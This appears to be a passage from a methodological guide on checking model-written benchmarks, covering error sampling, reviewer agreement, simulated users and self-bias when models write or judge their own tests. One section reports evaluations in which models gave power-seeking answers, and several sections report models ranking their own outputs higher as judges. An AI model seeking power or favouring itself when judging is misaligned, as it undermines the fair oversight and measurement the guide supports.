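If reviewers check 200 randomly chosen items and find no errors, the full set could still contain some. If a fraction p of all items are faulty, the chance of drawing 200 good ones is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. A builder can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5%, which allows about 100 faulty tasks in a set the size of IBA-Bench. For a sample with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 clean items.

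If reviewers find 10 faulty items in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7% to 9.0%. Across 6,962 tasks, that means about 190 to 620 faulty ones. Finding 50 faulty items in a sample of 1,000 gives the same estimate but a narrower interval, 3.8% to 6.5%.

Correcting the 10 errors hardly improves the set, because about 340 remain if 5% of the other 6,762 tasks are also faulty. The sample is useful because it can reveal a common cause, such as a badly worded prompt, which the builder can fix everywhere. The second sample must include the regenerated items, and it must be new because the known errors in the first have already been corrected.

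These calculations also assume that errors are independent, but all of a character's dialogues depend on the same profile. If MMRole's dialogues were spread evenly over its 85 characters, a random sample of 200 would miss about eight characters. A builder should therefore check every profile and use sampling only for the dialogues.

The interval also covers only the errors that reviewers notice. A builder can estimate how many they miss by planting known errors in the material. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about a quarter of the real ones too, so the true total is probably about 13 rather than the 10 real errors they found.

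### When 92% agreement means little

Many builders report how often two reviewers agreed, but this number can be misleading when nearly every item is good. Suppose two reviewers check the same 200 dialogues. Each accepts 95% of them, and they agree on 184, or 92%.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 182 | 8 | 190 |
| First reviewer rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
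| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Two people who accepted 95% of the dialogues at random, without reading them, would both accept 0.95² of them and both reject 0.05². They would therefore agree on 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

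The low kappa reflects a real problem. The check is meant to find bad dialogues, and the two reviewers disagree about which ones are bad. They agree that most dialogues are fine, but of the 18 that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only two.

Song and colleagues used another measure, Gwet's AC1, because it is less sensitive to such lopsided labels. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average acceptance rate. In the example this is 0.095, so AC1 is about 0.91. Like the 92%, this figure alone would not show the disagreement over the bad dialogues.

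It is best to publish the four counts in the table, since readers can calculate every measure from them. A paper with room for only a few numbers should report the acceptance rates and the agreement on rejections alongside kappa. In the example, the two reviewers made 20 rejections in total. Both rejected the same two dialogues, which accounts for four of the 20, so agreement on rejections is 20%. RoleCDE's second check also had high agreement, with all four reviewers accepting 92.21% of the groups, but the correlations between pairs of reviewers were more modest, at 0.53 to 0.58. This correlation is the same as kappa for yes-or-no labels with equal acceptance rates, so RoleCDE's reviewers agreed about the bad items far more often than the two in the example.

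IBA-Bench's results show why the counts matter. The paper reports agreement and AC1 but not how many tasks failed. If Song and colleagues used the standard formula, readers can work out the share of human labels that were passes from those two figures. For the question about the user's role and preferences, agreement of 85.1% and an AC1 of 0.72 imply a share of only about 63%, assuming that most labels were passes. Both reviewers would then have failed nearly 30% of the sampled tasks on this question, much more than the 10% of tasks that were revised. There may be an explanation, such as a different calculation, but readers can't check this without the counts.

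### What reviewers miss

Two reviewers who reject different items are probably both missing errors. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked animals in a second, and the same method can estimate the number of errors. In the example, the second reviewer also rejected 10 dialogues, but only two of them were among the first reviewer's 10. This suggests that the second reviewer detects 20% of bad dialogues and that there are about 50 in total. The estimate is very rough with an overlap of two, and it is too high if some of the rejections were mistaken. Even so, the 18 dialogues that at least one reviewer rejected are not a reliable count of the errors.

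The most obvious kind of error that reviewers miss is a false statement that reads smoothly. Awkward wording makes a reader slow down, but GPT-4 writes a false date as smoothly as a true one. Reviewers catch more of these errors if they have to point to the sentence in the source that supports each important claim. This is slow, but it can be limited to names, dates, relationships and quotations.

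Omissions, such as the missing sister in Bobby's profile, are harder to notice because there is no text to check. To catch them, a reviewer can list the five or six most important facts about the character before opening the profile, then see which are missing.

Some faults appear only across the whole set. "I am Iron Man" is a good ending for one dialogue, but not for half of them. Reviewers will miss this repetition if each one sees only a few dialogues by every character. It helps to give one person all of a character's dialogues and to count repeated phrases with a program. The measures of sameness discussed earlier can check for repetition among the characters themselves.

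Reviewers may also defer to the model. Someone who sees a finished reference answer is likely to ask whether it is acceptable, when it would be better to ask whether the character would say it, so a mild, polite line for Thanos could easily pass. For a sample of items, reviewers could write down what the reply should do, such as threaten, refuse or lie, before they read the reference answer.

### Letting models direct the checking

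Models can't replace the reviewers, but they can help select what the reviewers should read. In DyadMem, rules and models flagged suspected errors on the reviewer's screen, but only people could change the answers.

Having a model flag suspect dialogues first can greatly reduce the amount people need to read. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 dialogues are faulty, and that a model flags 1,000 dialogues, including 400 of the faulty ones. People who read all the flagged dialogues will find up to 400 errors, whereas reading 1,000 at random would turn up about 50. But 100 faulty dialogues remain among the 9,000 that the model didn't flag, and people won't find any of them unless they also read a random sample of the 9,000. If they read 300 and find no errors, the error rate among the unflagged dialogues is probably below 1%.

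The choice of checking model also matters. A model that has learned the false claim that Socrates wrote books will put it in his profile and then approve it. Running the check twice doesn't help, because both runs can make the same mistake. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label their 200 tasks in two separate runs, which agreed on 94.0% of the labels, while the two people agreed on 80.2%. This shows that GPT-5.4 is consistent, but not that its labels are correct. The paper doesn't report how often its labels matched the people's.

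The published figures suggest that GPT-5.4 approved many tasks that both human checkers rejected. The same calculation gives a pass rate on role and preferences of about 63% for the humans and between 90% and 97% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1, an earlier model from the same developer, wrote the tasks.

A model from another developer is a safer choice, though it may have learned some of the same errors from the same websites. Giving the checker the source text helps more, as in the atomic-fact audit described earlier, because it can compare two passages instead of relying on its training data. It should also quote the passage behind each verdict, so that a person can confirm or reject it in a few seconds.

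## Comparing model-written with human-written test material

MMRole could be a poor test even if reviewers checked every dialogue and found nothing wrong. It would be too easy if a friendly, generic reply suited most of the questions, and too narrow if Iron Man only commented on food. It would measure the wrong thing if a tested model could answer from its memory of the films and ignore the profile. Reviewers who read one dialogue at a time are unlikely to notice these problems, but a benchmark builder can look for them by having people write material to the same brief and comparing the two sets.

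Model-written and human-written test material can be compared on validity, difficulty and ranking agreement. An item is valid if it follows the brief, tests the intended ability and comes with a correct answer. A test's difficulty is the share of its items that models get wrong. Ranking agreement is how closely two tests put the same models in the same order. Spearman correlation measures this from the order alone, and Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 when there is none.

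Two tests can differ in difficulty and still rank models in the same order. If every model scores 15 points higher on the model-written version than on the human-written one, a buyer would choose the same model with either test. But the easier version would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the best model is good enough to use.

### 154 tests from 2022

An early large experiment with model-written tests came from the AI company Anthropic in 2022. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) used language models to produce tests of 154 behaviours, including personality traits, political views and a stated desire for power. For 133 of them, a model wrote statements that a person with a certain trait would agree or disagree with. One statement in the test of openness is "I dislike reading fictional stories." The researchers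 sampled 5,000 statements of each kind. A second model judged whether each statement was of the intended kind, and the researchers kept the ones it was most confident about, up to 500 of each kind.

Crowd workers then checked at least 100 items from each test, with three workers per item. They rated the items' relevance 4.4 out of 5 on average. By majority vote, 95.5% of the items had the correct label and 94.5% were unambiguous. The workers also noticed that quality was lower on complex topics, that variety was limited and that most statements expressed a strong version of the trait. The selection method may have caused the last problem, because a model is most confident about blunt statements.

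A 2024 re-examination covered another part of the same release, about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 possible risks from advanced AI. Roughly a third were human-written and the rest model-written. A model should answer both kinds similarly if they measure the same thing, but the rate at which GPT-3.5 gave the risky answer differed by 14 percentage points on average between the two kinds, and Claude 3 Haiku's differed by 23. On the questions about seeking power, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written ones and 88% of the model-written ones.

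That last gap may be an artefact, because the re-examination also found that the power-seeking questions had an inverted answer key. If the comparison used the uncorrected key for the model-written questions, Haiku's 88% should have been 12%, and the gap should have been 13 points in the opposite direction. Other faults were easier to see, such as answer options that included notes like "PICK THIS", items with no question, and questions that appeared more than ten times.

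The researchers used newer models to write replacement questions that reduced the average gap to 2 or 3 points. This worked only after they gave the models topics from the human-written questions, so part of the original gap probably came from subject matter rather than quality.

GPT-4o mini also graded the original questions from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, despite the faults described above, and the human-written ones averaged 7.2. A grader that reads each question separately can't penalise duplicates, and a few useless items barely change an average. The scoring guide also reserved the highest marks for realistic scenarios with sophisticated answers, which language models write easily. A high grade from a model is therefore weak evidence that a test works.

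### Valid questions that are easier

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) directly compared the validity and difficulty of model-written and human-written tests. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests originally written by crowd workers: CondaQA, which tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting numbers in a passage.

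Both tests also use small edits to check whether a model is consistent. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns, but his guitar and car survive. In the edited version, only the car survives. A model that understands both versions should give different answers when asked whether he could still use the guitar.

Getting valid questions took several rounds of prompting. Instructions meant for crowd workers produced poor results. With the first prompts written for the model, only 37.5% of its CondaQA questions and 25% of its DROP questions were valid, in samples of 16. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo write eight questions for each passage and kept the first to pass a series of model-run filters. In larger final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. All 16 questions sampled from the final DROP prompt had been valid,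 but a sample of that size with no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below about 17%.

Sixteen researchers in natural language processing then judged human-written and model-written items side by side, in random order. They considered 64.5% of the model's CondaQA questions valid and 58.1% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. In five of the six categories of question and edit, they preferred the model's version more often than the human one, sometimes by a tiny margin. Gill and colleagues think this is because the model's items were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally, while the crowd workers sometimes interpreted them in their own way.

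For the difficulty test, the researchers kept only the model-written items that one of them had judged valid and on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA. For DROP, it shows a score from 0 to 100 for how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Tested model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
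|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written versions, by 0.4 to 14.3 points on CondaQA and by 16.6 to 24.1 points on DROP. Self-bias, the subject of the next section, can't be the main reason for the DROP gap, because Llama and Qwen gained about as much as GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions.

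Part of the DROP gap exists because the crowd workers had to write questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer, while GPT-4 Turbo did not. CondaQA is therefore the fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller. Gill and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the filters removed some difficulty along with the errors.

All five models kept the same order on DROP (Spearman correlation 1), but the order changed on CondaQA (−0.3), where GPT-4o moved from last place with human-written material to first with model-written material, and Llama fell from first to third. The CondaQA ranking by consistency, which is how often a model answers a question correctly for all four versions of a passage, also changed. Llama's consistency was 51.2% with human-written material and 36.4% with model-written material, while the three OpenAI models improved. These percentages would fit only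 about 44 sets of passages in each version of the test, so chance could explain some of the movement.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Several newer role-playing benchmarks have a model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such simulated users behave like people. It uses τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. For the study, 451 people played the same customers on all 165 tasks, with three people per task, and were compared with 31 models. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

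The simulated customers were wordier and more polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. It used polite expressions in 49.0% of messages, and people did so in 15.3%. To turn such differences into a score, Zhou and colleagues used a measure of overlap:

score = 100 × 2 × min(model, human) / (model + human)

For politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. They averaged such scores within each of four areas: style, how customers give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. Their overall index is the average of these four scores and two others. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match those with real customers, and the other measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the service match people's.

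When the researchers compared people with other people, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. CoSER-8B, a small model trained to play characters from novels, scored 67.2.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. Simulated customers gave more details at the start and rarely got angry, which made the agent's job easier. But a lower success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic. The agent did worse with CoSER-8B and three other specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' poor understanding of complex instructions.

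Prompting for more humanlike behavior did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because other aspects of its behavior became less like people's.

The study also raises doubts about τ-bench's automatic scoring. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successes. A human comparison can therefore reveal faults in the scoring as well as in the test material.

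Results also depend on which people take part. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 of the shop tasks with participants from four countries and GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. On all 115 shop tasks, the success rate went from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer was changed.

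The researchers also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of that difference is probably a selection effect, because they chose these tasks after the agent had failed on all five simulated runs, and it would have succeeded at some of them on a sixth. This explanation works less well for the tasks with 60% success in simulation, where the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, but there were only three such tasks.

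### BenchMaker

The strongest case for model-written tests comes from BenchMaker, a system that Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, designed to produce a benchmark from a short description of the ability to test. It works in four main steps:

1. A writer model lists attributes that questions could have, and ways to make them harder. The program combines these at random for variety.
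2. The model writes five candidate questions with answers, checking each part as it goes, and the program keeps the one that differs most from earlier questions.
3. The model answers the chosen question several times without seeing the stored answer. The share of attempts that disagree with the stored answer becomes the difficulty rating. If the most common attempt disagrees, the model compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one.
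4. The hardest questions so far become examples for the next ones, so difficulty rises as the set grows.

One study used GPT-4o mini to write sets of 500 questions and tested 21 models on them. The Pearson correlation between the models' scores on these sets and their scores on human-written benchmarks was 0.931 for mathematics, 0.946 for common sense and 0.969 for language understanding. Each language question cost half a cent and took 0.38 minutes to generate, so a set of 500 would cost about $2.50. The correlation was lower for smaller sets, at 0.898 for 125 questions.

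BenchMaker's questions were also hard, unlike the model-written ones in the CondaQA and DROP experiment. On the hardest part of the mathematics set, the tested models got 65.0% of questions wrong, compared with 65.2% on the human-written benchmark. Without the steps that raise difficulty, they got 43.4% wrong. Some of the increase may come from wrong answer keys, because the correctness score for answer keys fell from 0.987 to 0.922 with these steps. In a manual check of 80 questions, three had wrong answers and three were confusing, so 7.5% were flawed.

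The high correlations are less surprising given how widely the 21 models range in ability. They include Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and the far stronger DeepSeek-V3. Almost any reasonable test would rank these two correctly, and a few such pairs can produce a high correlation even if the test confuses models of similar strength. The five models in the CondaQA comparison were much closer together, scoring between 69.8 and 81.0 on the human-written test, and their order changed on the model-written one. A builder choosing between two leading models should compute the correlation among the leading models only.

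### How wrong answers affect a comparison

BenchMaker comes with a formula for deciding whether one model is really better than another when some stored answers are wrong. Suppose that a fraction K of the questions have wrong answers, and that a model matches these wrong answers with probability p. If θ is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, its expected score is

π = (1 − K)θ + Kp.

If p is the same for models A and B, subtracting one score from the other removes it:

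π_A − π_B = (1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B).

Wrong answers then shrink the gap between the models but can't reverse it. With N questions, the test statistic is

z = d / √((v_A + v_B) / N),

where d is A's score minus B's, and each model's v is its score multiplied by one minus that score.

If A scores 70% and B scores 64% on 500 questions, the numerator is 0.06 and the denominator is √((0.21 + 0.2304) / 500), or about 0.0297, so z is about 2.02. If A were no better than B, a lead this large would occur about 2% of the time. The calculation doesn't use K, so the builder doesn't need to know the error rate. At BenchMaker's 7.5% error rate, the gap on sound questions would be 0.06 / 0.925, or about 6.5 points. Errors still make the gap harder to detect, because they shrink it.

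The formula's weak point is its assumption that both models match wrong answers equally often. A model related to the one that wrote the questions may have learned the same false facts. If A matched 90% of the wrong answers and B matched 10%, A would gain 0.075 × 0.8, or 6 percentage points, over B. This would account for A's whole lead, but the formula would still give z = 2.02. A builder who suspects this should remove the faulty questions instead of relying on the formula.

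### What applies to role-playing

The exact gaps in the CondaQA and DROP results don't transfer to role-playing, because most lines of dialogue have no single correct reply. The finding that reviewers can prefer easier material probably does transfer, because people who check dialogues also compare them with written rules, and simple, predictable lines are the least likely to break those rules.

The customer-service results are most relevant to benchmarks like TRACE Bench, in which a model plays the user throughout. They suggest that this simulated user will too rarely be rude, vague or impatient. It is less clear that this would raise scores, since a chat with Henry O'Malley involves no task. MMRole's model-written users may be just as cooperative.

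BenchMaker's result closest to role-playing is on creative writing, where its correlation with a human-made benchmark was 0.972. A model scored the responses using a list of criteria. If that judge gives higher scores to one model's style, it will do so on both benchmarks and raise the correlation, whatever the quality of the writing tasks. The formula for wrong answers would also need to change, because it assumes that a reply is either right or wrong.

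Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used a negotiation training exercise with a scripted virtual character. A version of Llama 3 trained on 90 similar scenarios wrote an alternative to each of the character's 23 lines, and 38 people compared the two versions. Fewer than half preferred the model's line at 20 of the 23 points. Ratings of the human-written lines rose slightly as the conversation went on, while those of the model's lines fell. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the human-written lines gained 0.029 points per turn on the model's, or about 0.6 over the whole conversation.

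This was a single scenario, and the human-written lines had an advantage because the other speaker's lines came from the same script. A similar decline would still matter for a benchmark that takes reference answers from random points in a dialogue, as MMRole does, because the later answers could be worse. In spoken role-play, listeners in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) rated human recordings only 0.64 points above GPT-4o's for style on a five-point scale, but almost twice as high for realism. Part of the difference in realism may come from the voices rather than the words, but the result suggests that raters should score realism separately.

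### A small human-written comparison set

The customer-service researchers recommend testing broadly with simulated users and repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people. A builder could do the same for a benchmark like MMRole with 100 pairs of items:

1. Choose 20 characters, including established and invented ones, villains, and people from several countries. Choose five pictures for each.
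2. Give the human writers the same profiles, pictures and instructions as the writer model. If people must write questions that defeat an existing model, the writer model must too.
3. Hire several writers who know the characters, and don't show them the model's version. Each writes a short dialogue history, a question and a reference answer. Writers must not use a language model.
4. Mix the two sets and have the same reviewers check both without knowing who wrote what. Report how many items of each kind they reject.
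5. Run every tested model on both sets, once with the full profile and once with only the character's name. The drop in score without the profile shows how much an item depends on it.
6. Have people score a sample of the replies for faithfulness to the character and for realism. Use a judge model for the rest.

MMRole divides the mark for each reply by the mark for the reference answer. The comparison here should use the reply's own mark instead, because a weak reference in one set would otherwise raise every model's score on that set and make the material look easier than it is.

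To compare difficulty, the builder subtracts a model's score on each model-written item from its score on the human-written partner, then averages the five differences for each character. The builder treats these 20 averages as the sample because items about the same character are not independent. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 on a ten-point scale, the 95% margin of error is about 0.37 points, which is enough to detect a large difference in difficulty but not a small one.

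Model rankings will differ somewhat even between two halves of the same test, so the comparison needs a baseline. To get one, the builder can repeatedly split the characters into two groups of ten and compare the models' rankings on the model-written items for each group. The builder can then repeat this with human-written items for one group and model-written items for the other. If agreement is clearly lower with the mixed items, then whether a human or a model wrote them affects the ranking. The builder should then read the items on which the models changed places, because the human-written ones may be the faulty ones.

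## Scores when the writer model is also tested or judges

Self-bias is the advantage a model gains on a benchmark that it wrote or judges, and closely related models may share that advantage. MMRole evaluated GPT-4 Turbo on a test that GPT-4 had written, using a judge trained on GPT-4's marks to compare GPT-4 Turbo's replies with GPT-4's reference answers. Any habits the two models share could have helped GPT-4 Turbo at each stage.

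### Measuring self-bias

A high score on a model's own test doesn't prove self-bias, because the test may be easy for every model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare the model with other models twice, on its own benchmark and on a human-written one for the same ability:

relative score = model's score / average score of the comparison models

self-bias = relative score on its own benchmark − relative score on the human-written benchmark

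Suppose a model scores 0.84 on a test it wrote, and the comparison models average 0.70. Its relative score is 0.84 / 0.70, or 1.20. On a human-written test it scores 0.66 and the others average 0.60, so its relative score is 1.10. Its self-bias is 1.20 − 1.10, or 0.10. Without self-bias it would have scored 1.10 × 0.70, or 0.77, on its own test, so writing the test raised its score by seven percentage points.

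These researchers used BenchMaker, which several of them had built, to have seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. All seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took all the tests. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The formula works for a single model only if the human-written test is fair. A model trained on that test will score too high on it, which hides some of its self-bias. The inflated score also raises the comparison models' average, which makes the other models' self-bias look larger. A statistical check found signs of such training for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. This doesn't affect the averages of 0.103 and 0.058, because the seven models were also the comparison models and their relative scores on any one test always average exactly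 1.

### Wrong answers, topics and style

A model could do better on a test it wrote because the answer key contains the model's own mistakes, because the model chose topics it knows well, or because it understands its own wording more easily. Yuan and colleagues estimated each effect by letting the model supply only the part of the benchmark that would cause it. The percentages are each effect's share of the total of all three.

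| Cause | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Answers to human-written questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of topics | Questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The three effects in mathematics add up to 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so they must overlap. The estimate for topics is less direct than the others. Ideally, people would have reworded and answered the models' questions, but this was too much work, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. Two of the seven models are also from OpenAI and may share some of o3-mini's mistakes. The largest effect, wrong answers, doesn't depend on o3-mini.

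A model agrees with its own answer key more often than with another model's, even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the question is whether Thanos would threaten or bargain in a scene. Model A chooses "threaten" 80% of the time and model B 30% of the time. If A writes the key and then takes the test, its two answers match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. For B the figure is 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. If one writes the key and the other takes the test, their answers match with a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over any group of models, agreement is never lower when each model uses its own key.

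In role-playing, a reference answer that misreads the character is the closest equivalent to a wrong answer in the key. If GPT-4 mistakes Li Bai's verses for everyday catchphrases when writing the reference, GPT-4 Turbo may well make the same mistake and match it. Style probably matters more in role-playing than it did in these experiments, because a role-playing judge gives marks for tone, while familiar wording in a mathematics test only helps a model to understand the question.

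### Pooling several writers

SILENCER's remedies need several writer models:

1. Each writer lists the features that questions could have, such as topics. Before writing any questions, it merges the best features from all the lists.
2. A randomly chosen writer rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. All the writers answer each question. The original writer then reads their reasoning and decides whether to change the stored answer.
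4. The program pools the tests. It starts with equal shares, then gives more weight to writers whose tests score the models much as the pooled test does. It repeats this until the weights stop changing.

The table shows the results for mathematics.

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
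| With equal pooling as well | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| With weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The starting correlation in mathematics is well below the 0.931 reported for BenchMaker, probably because these tests had 50 questions per subtopic instead of 500 and came from writer models of varying quality.

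Most of the reduction in self-bias came from pooling, and much of that reduction occurs because each model answers fewer of its own questions. If seven models write equal shares of a test, only a seventh of the questions each one answers are its own. With equal shares, self-bias was 0.031 for three writers and 0.008 for seven. Weighting made almost no difference with three writers because the program could not yet identify the most biased one. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

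Weighting is also risky for role-playing because it favours writer models that agree with the majority. If most models write villains too mildly, the program will give less weight to a model that doesn't.

### Writing, judging and doing both

SILENCER's questions have fixed answers, so it uses no judge. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich studied models that write the test, judge the replies, or do both. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The main task was translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, with 200 texts for each language.

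When one model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, it always ranked itself first. The table shows average ranks over the four languages, where 1 is best.

| Translations by | Gemini as writer and judge | GPT-4.1 as writer and judge | Claude as writer and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

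Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two models give it. For Claude, that is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550, so Claude ranked itself about half a place higher than the others did. This measure probably exaggerates self-bias, because when GPT-4.1 wrongly ranks itself first, it pushes Claude down and widens the gap between Claude's ranking of itself and the others' ranking of it.

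Two tests separated the effect of writing the texts from the effect of judging the translations. In the first, an independent scoring program judged translations of model-written texts. In the second, the models judged translations of human-written texts. The next table shows how many places each model gained as writer and as judge.

| Model | Writer only | Judge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.124 | 0.302 | 0.261 |
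| GPT-4.1 | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.093 | 0.303 | 0.550 |

All three models gained significantly more from both writing and judging than from writing alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained more from judging alone than from doing both, so only Claude's results clearly fit that conclusion. The judge-only test used different texts, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, judging seems to bias a tested model's scores more than writing does.

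The writer's advantage seems to come partly from a lack of variety. The prompt specified different topics, lengths and styles, yet each model's Bemba and Aymara texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Gemini repeated the same phrases over and over in 22.3% of its texts. One Aymara text about mobile phones kept repeating a single word, but Gemini translated it into a sensible sentence without the repetition. Other models were somewhat more likely to keep such repetition in English.

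Choosing more varied texts reduced the gain from writing alone. The gain was between 0.205 and 0.296 places with the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts. With the 50 most varied, it fell to 0.170 for Gemini and 0.195 for GPT-4.1 and disappeared for Claude. When the models also judged, variety reduced the gain less, and for GPT-4.1 it made no significant difference.

The experiment closest to role-playing used open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The three models wrote the questions and judged the answers. Gemini gained 0.385 places with questions in Bemba and almost nothing in English. GPT-4.1 gained about 0.2 places in both languages, but its English test also ranked the other two models slightly higher, on average, than the tests those two wrote, so not all of its English gain was favouritism. GPT-4 writes fluently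 in English and Chinese, the languages of MMRole, so the writer's advantage there may well be small. The judge's advantage could be larger, since judging tone and personality depends more on taste than judging a translation does.

A strong model can still write and judge a test that ranks much weaker models reliably. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote and judged a Bemba test for three open models, and all three ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. None of the tested models wrote or judged a test, so self-bias could not arise, and the differences between them were large. However, the agreement among the strong models doesn't show that people would have ranked the tested models the same way.

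### MMRole's scores

MMRole's judge marks the reply and the reference answer from 1 to 10 on each of eight criteria: following instructions, fluency, coherence, relevance to the picture, accuracy, personality, knowledge and tone. Before giving the marks for each criterion, it writes a short comparison of the two answers. The score is the reply's mark divided by the reference's, so a one-point lead raises the score more when the reference's mark is low. A 5 against a 4 gives 1.25, while a 10 against a 9 gives 1.11.

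Dai and colleagues wanted a judge that others could run without paying for GPT-4. They had GPT-4 mark the replies of ten general-purpose models to all 294 test questions, which produced 23,520 pairs of marks. They held out 320 pairs and trained QWen-VL-Chat, a small open model, on the rest. GPT-4 had already marked ten of the eleven models in the final ranking, so the ranking of those ten is probably close to GPT-4's own. The eleventh is MMRole-Agent, a role-playing model that Dai and colleagues trained.

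| Model | Overall | Fluency | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.157 | 1.070 | 1.219 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.099 | 1.032 | 1.168 |
| QWen-VL-Max | 1.028 | 1.012 | 1.042 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 1.027 | 1.007 | 1.053 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 1.021 | 1.007 | 1.052 |
| MMRole-Agent | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.924 |
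| Yi-VL-34B | 0.884 | 0.968 | 0.844 |
| QWen-VL-Chat | 0.843 | 0.954 | 0.778 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 0.829 | 0.919 | 0.776 |

The models differ about three times as much on personality as on fluency, which supports testing role-playing separately from general writing ability.

Four people compared pairs of replies to 20 questions, and the size of the judge's preferences correlated with theirs at 0.65, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4. Agreement was better on personality (0.73) than on tone (0.54), and worst on fluency (0.31), where the models differed little. These results are reasonable evidence that the judge can recognise a better reply, but very little evidence about self-bias, because GPT-4 Turbo would appear only about four times in 20 random pairs drawn from ten models.

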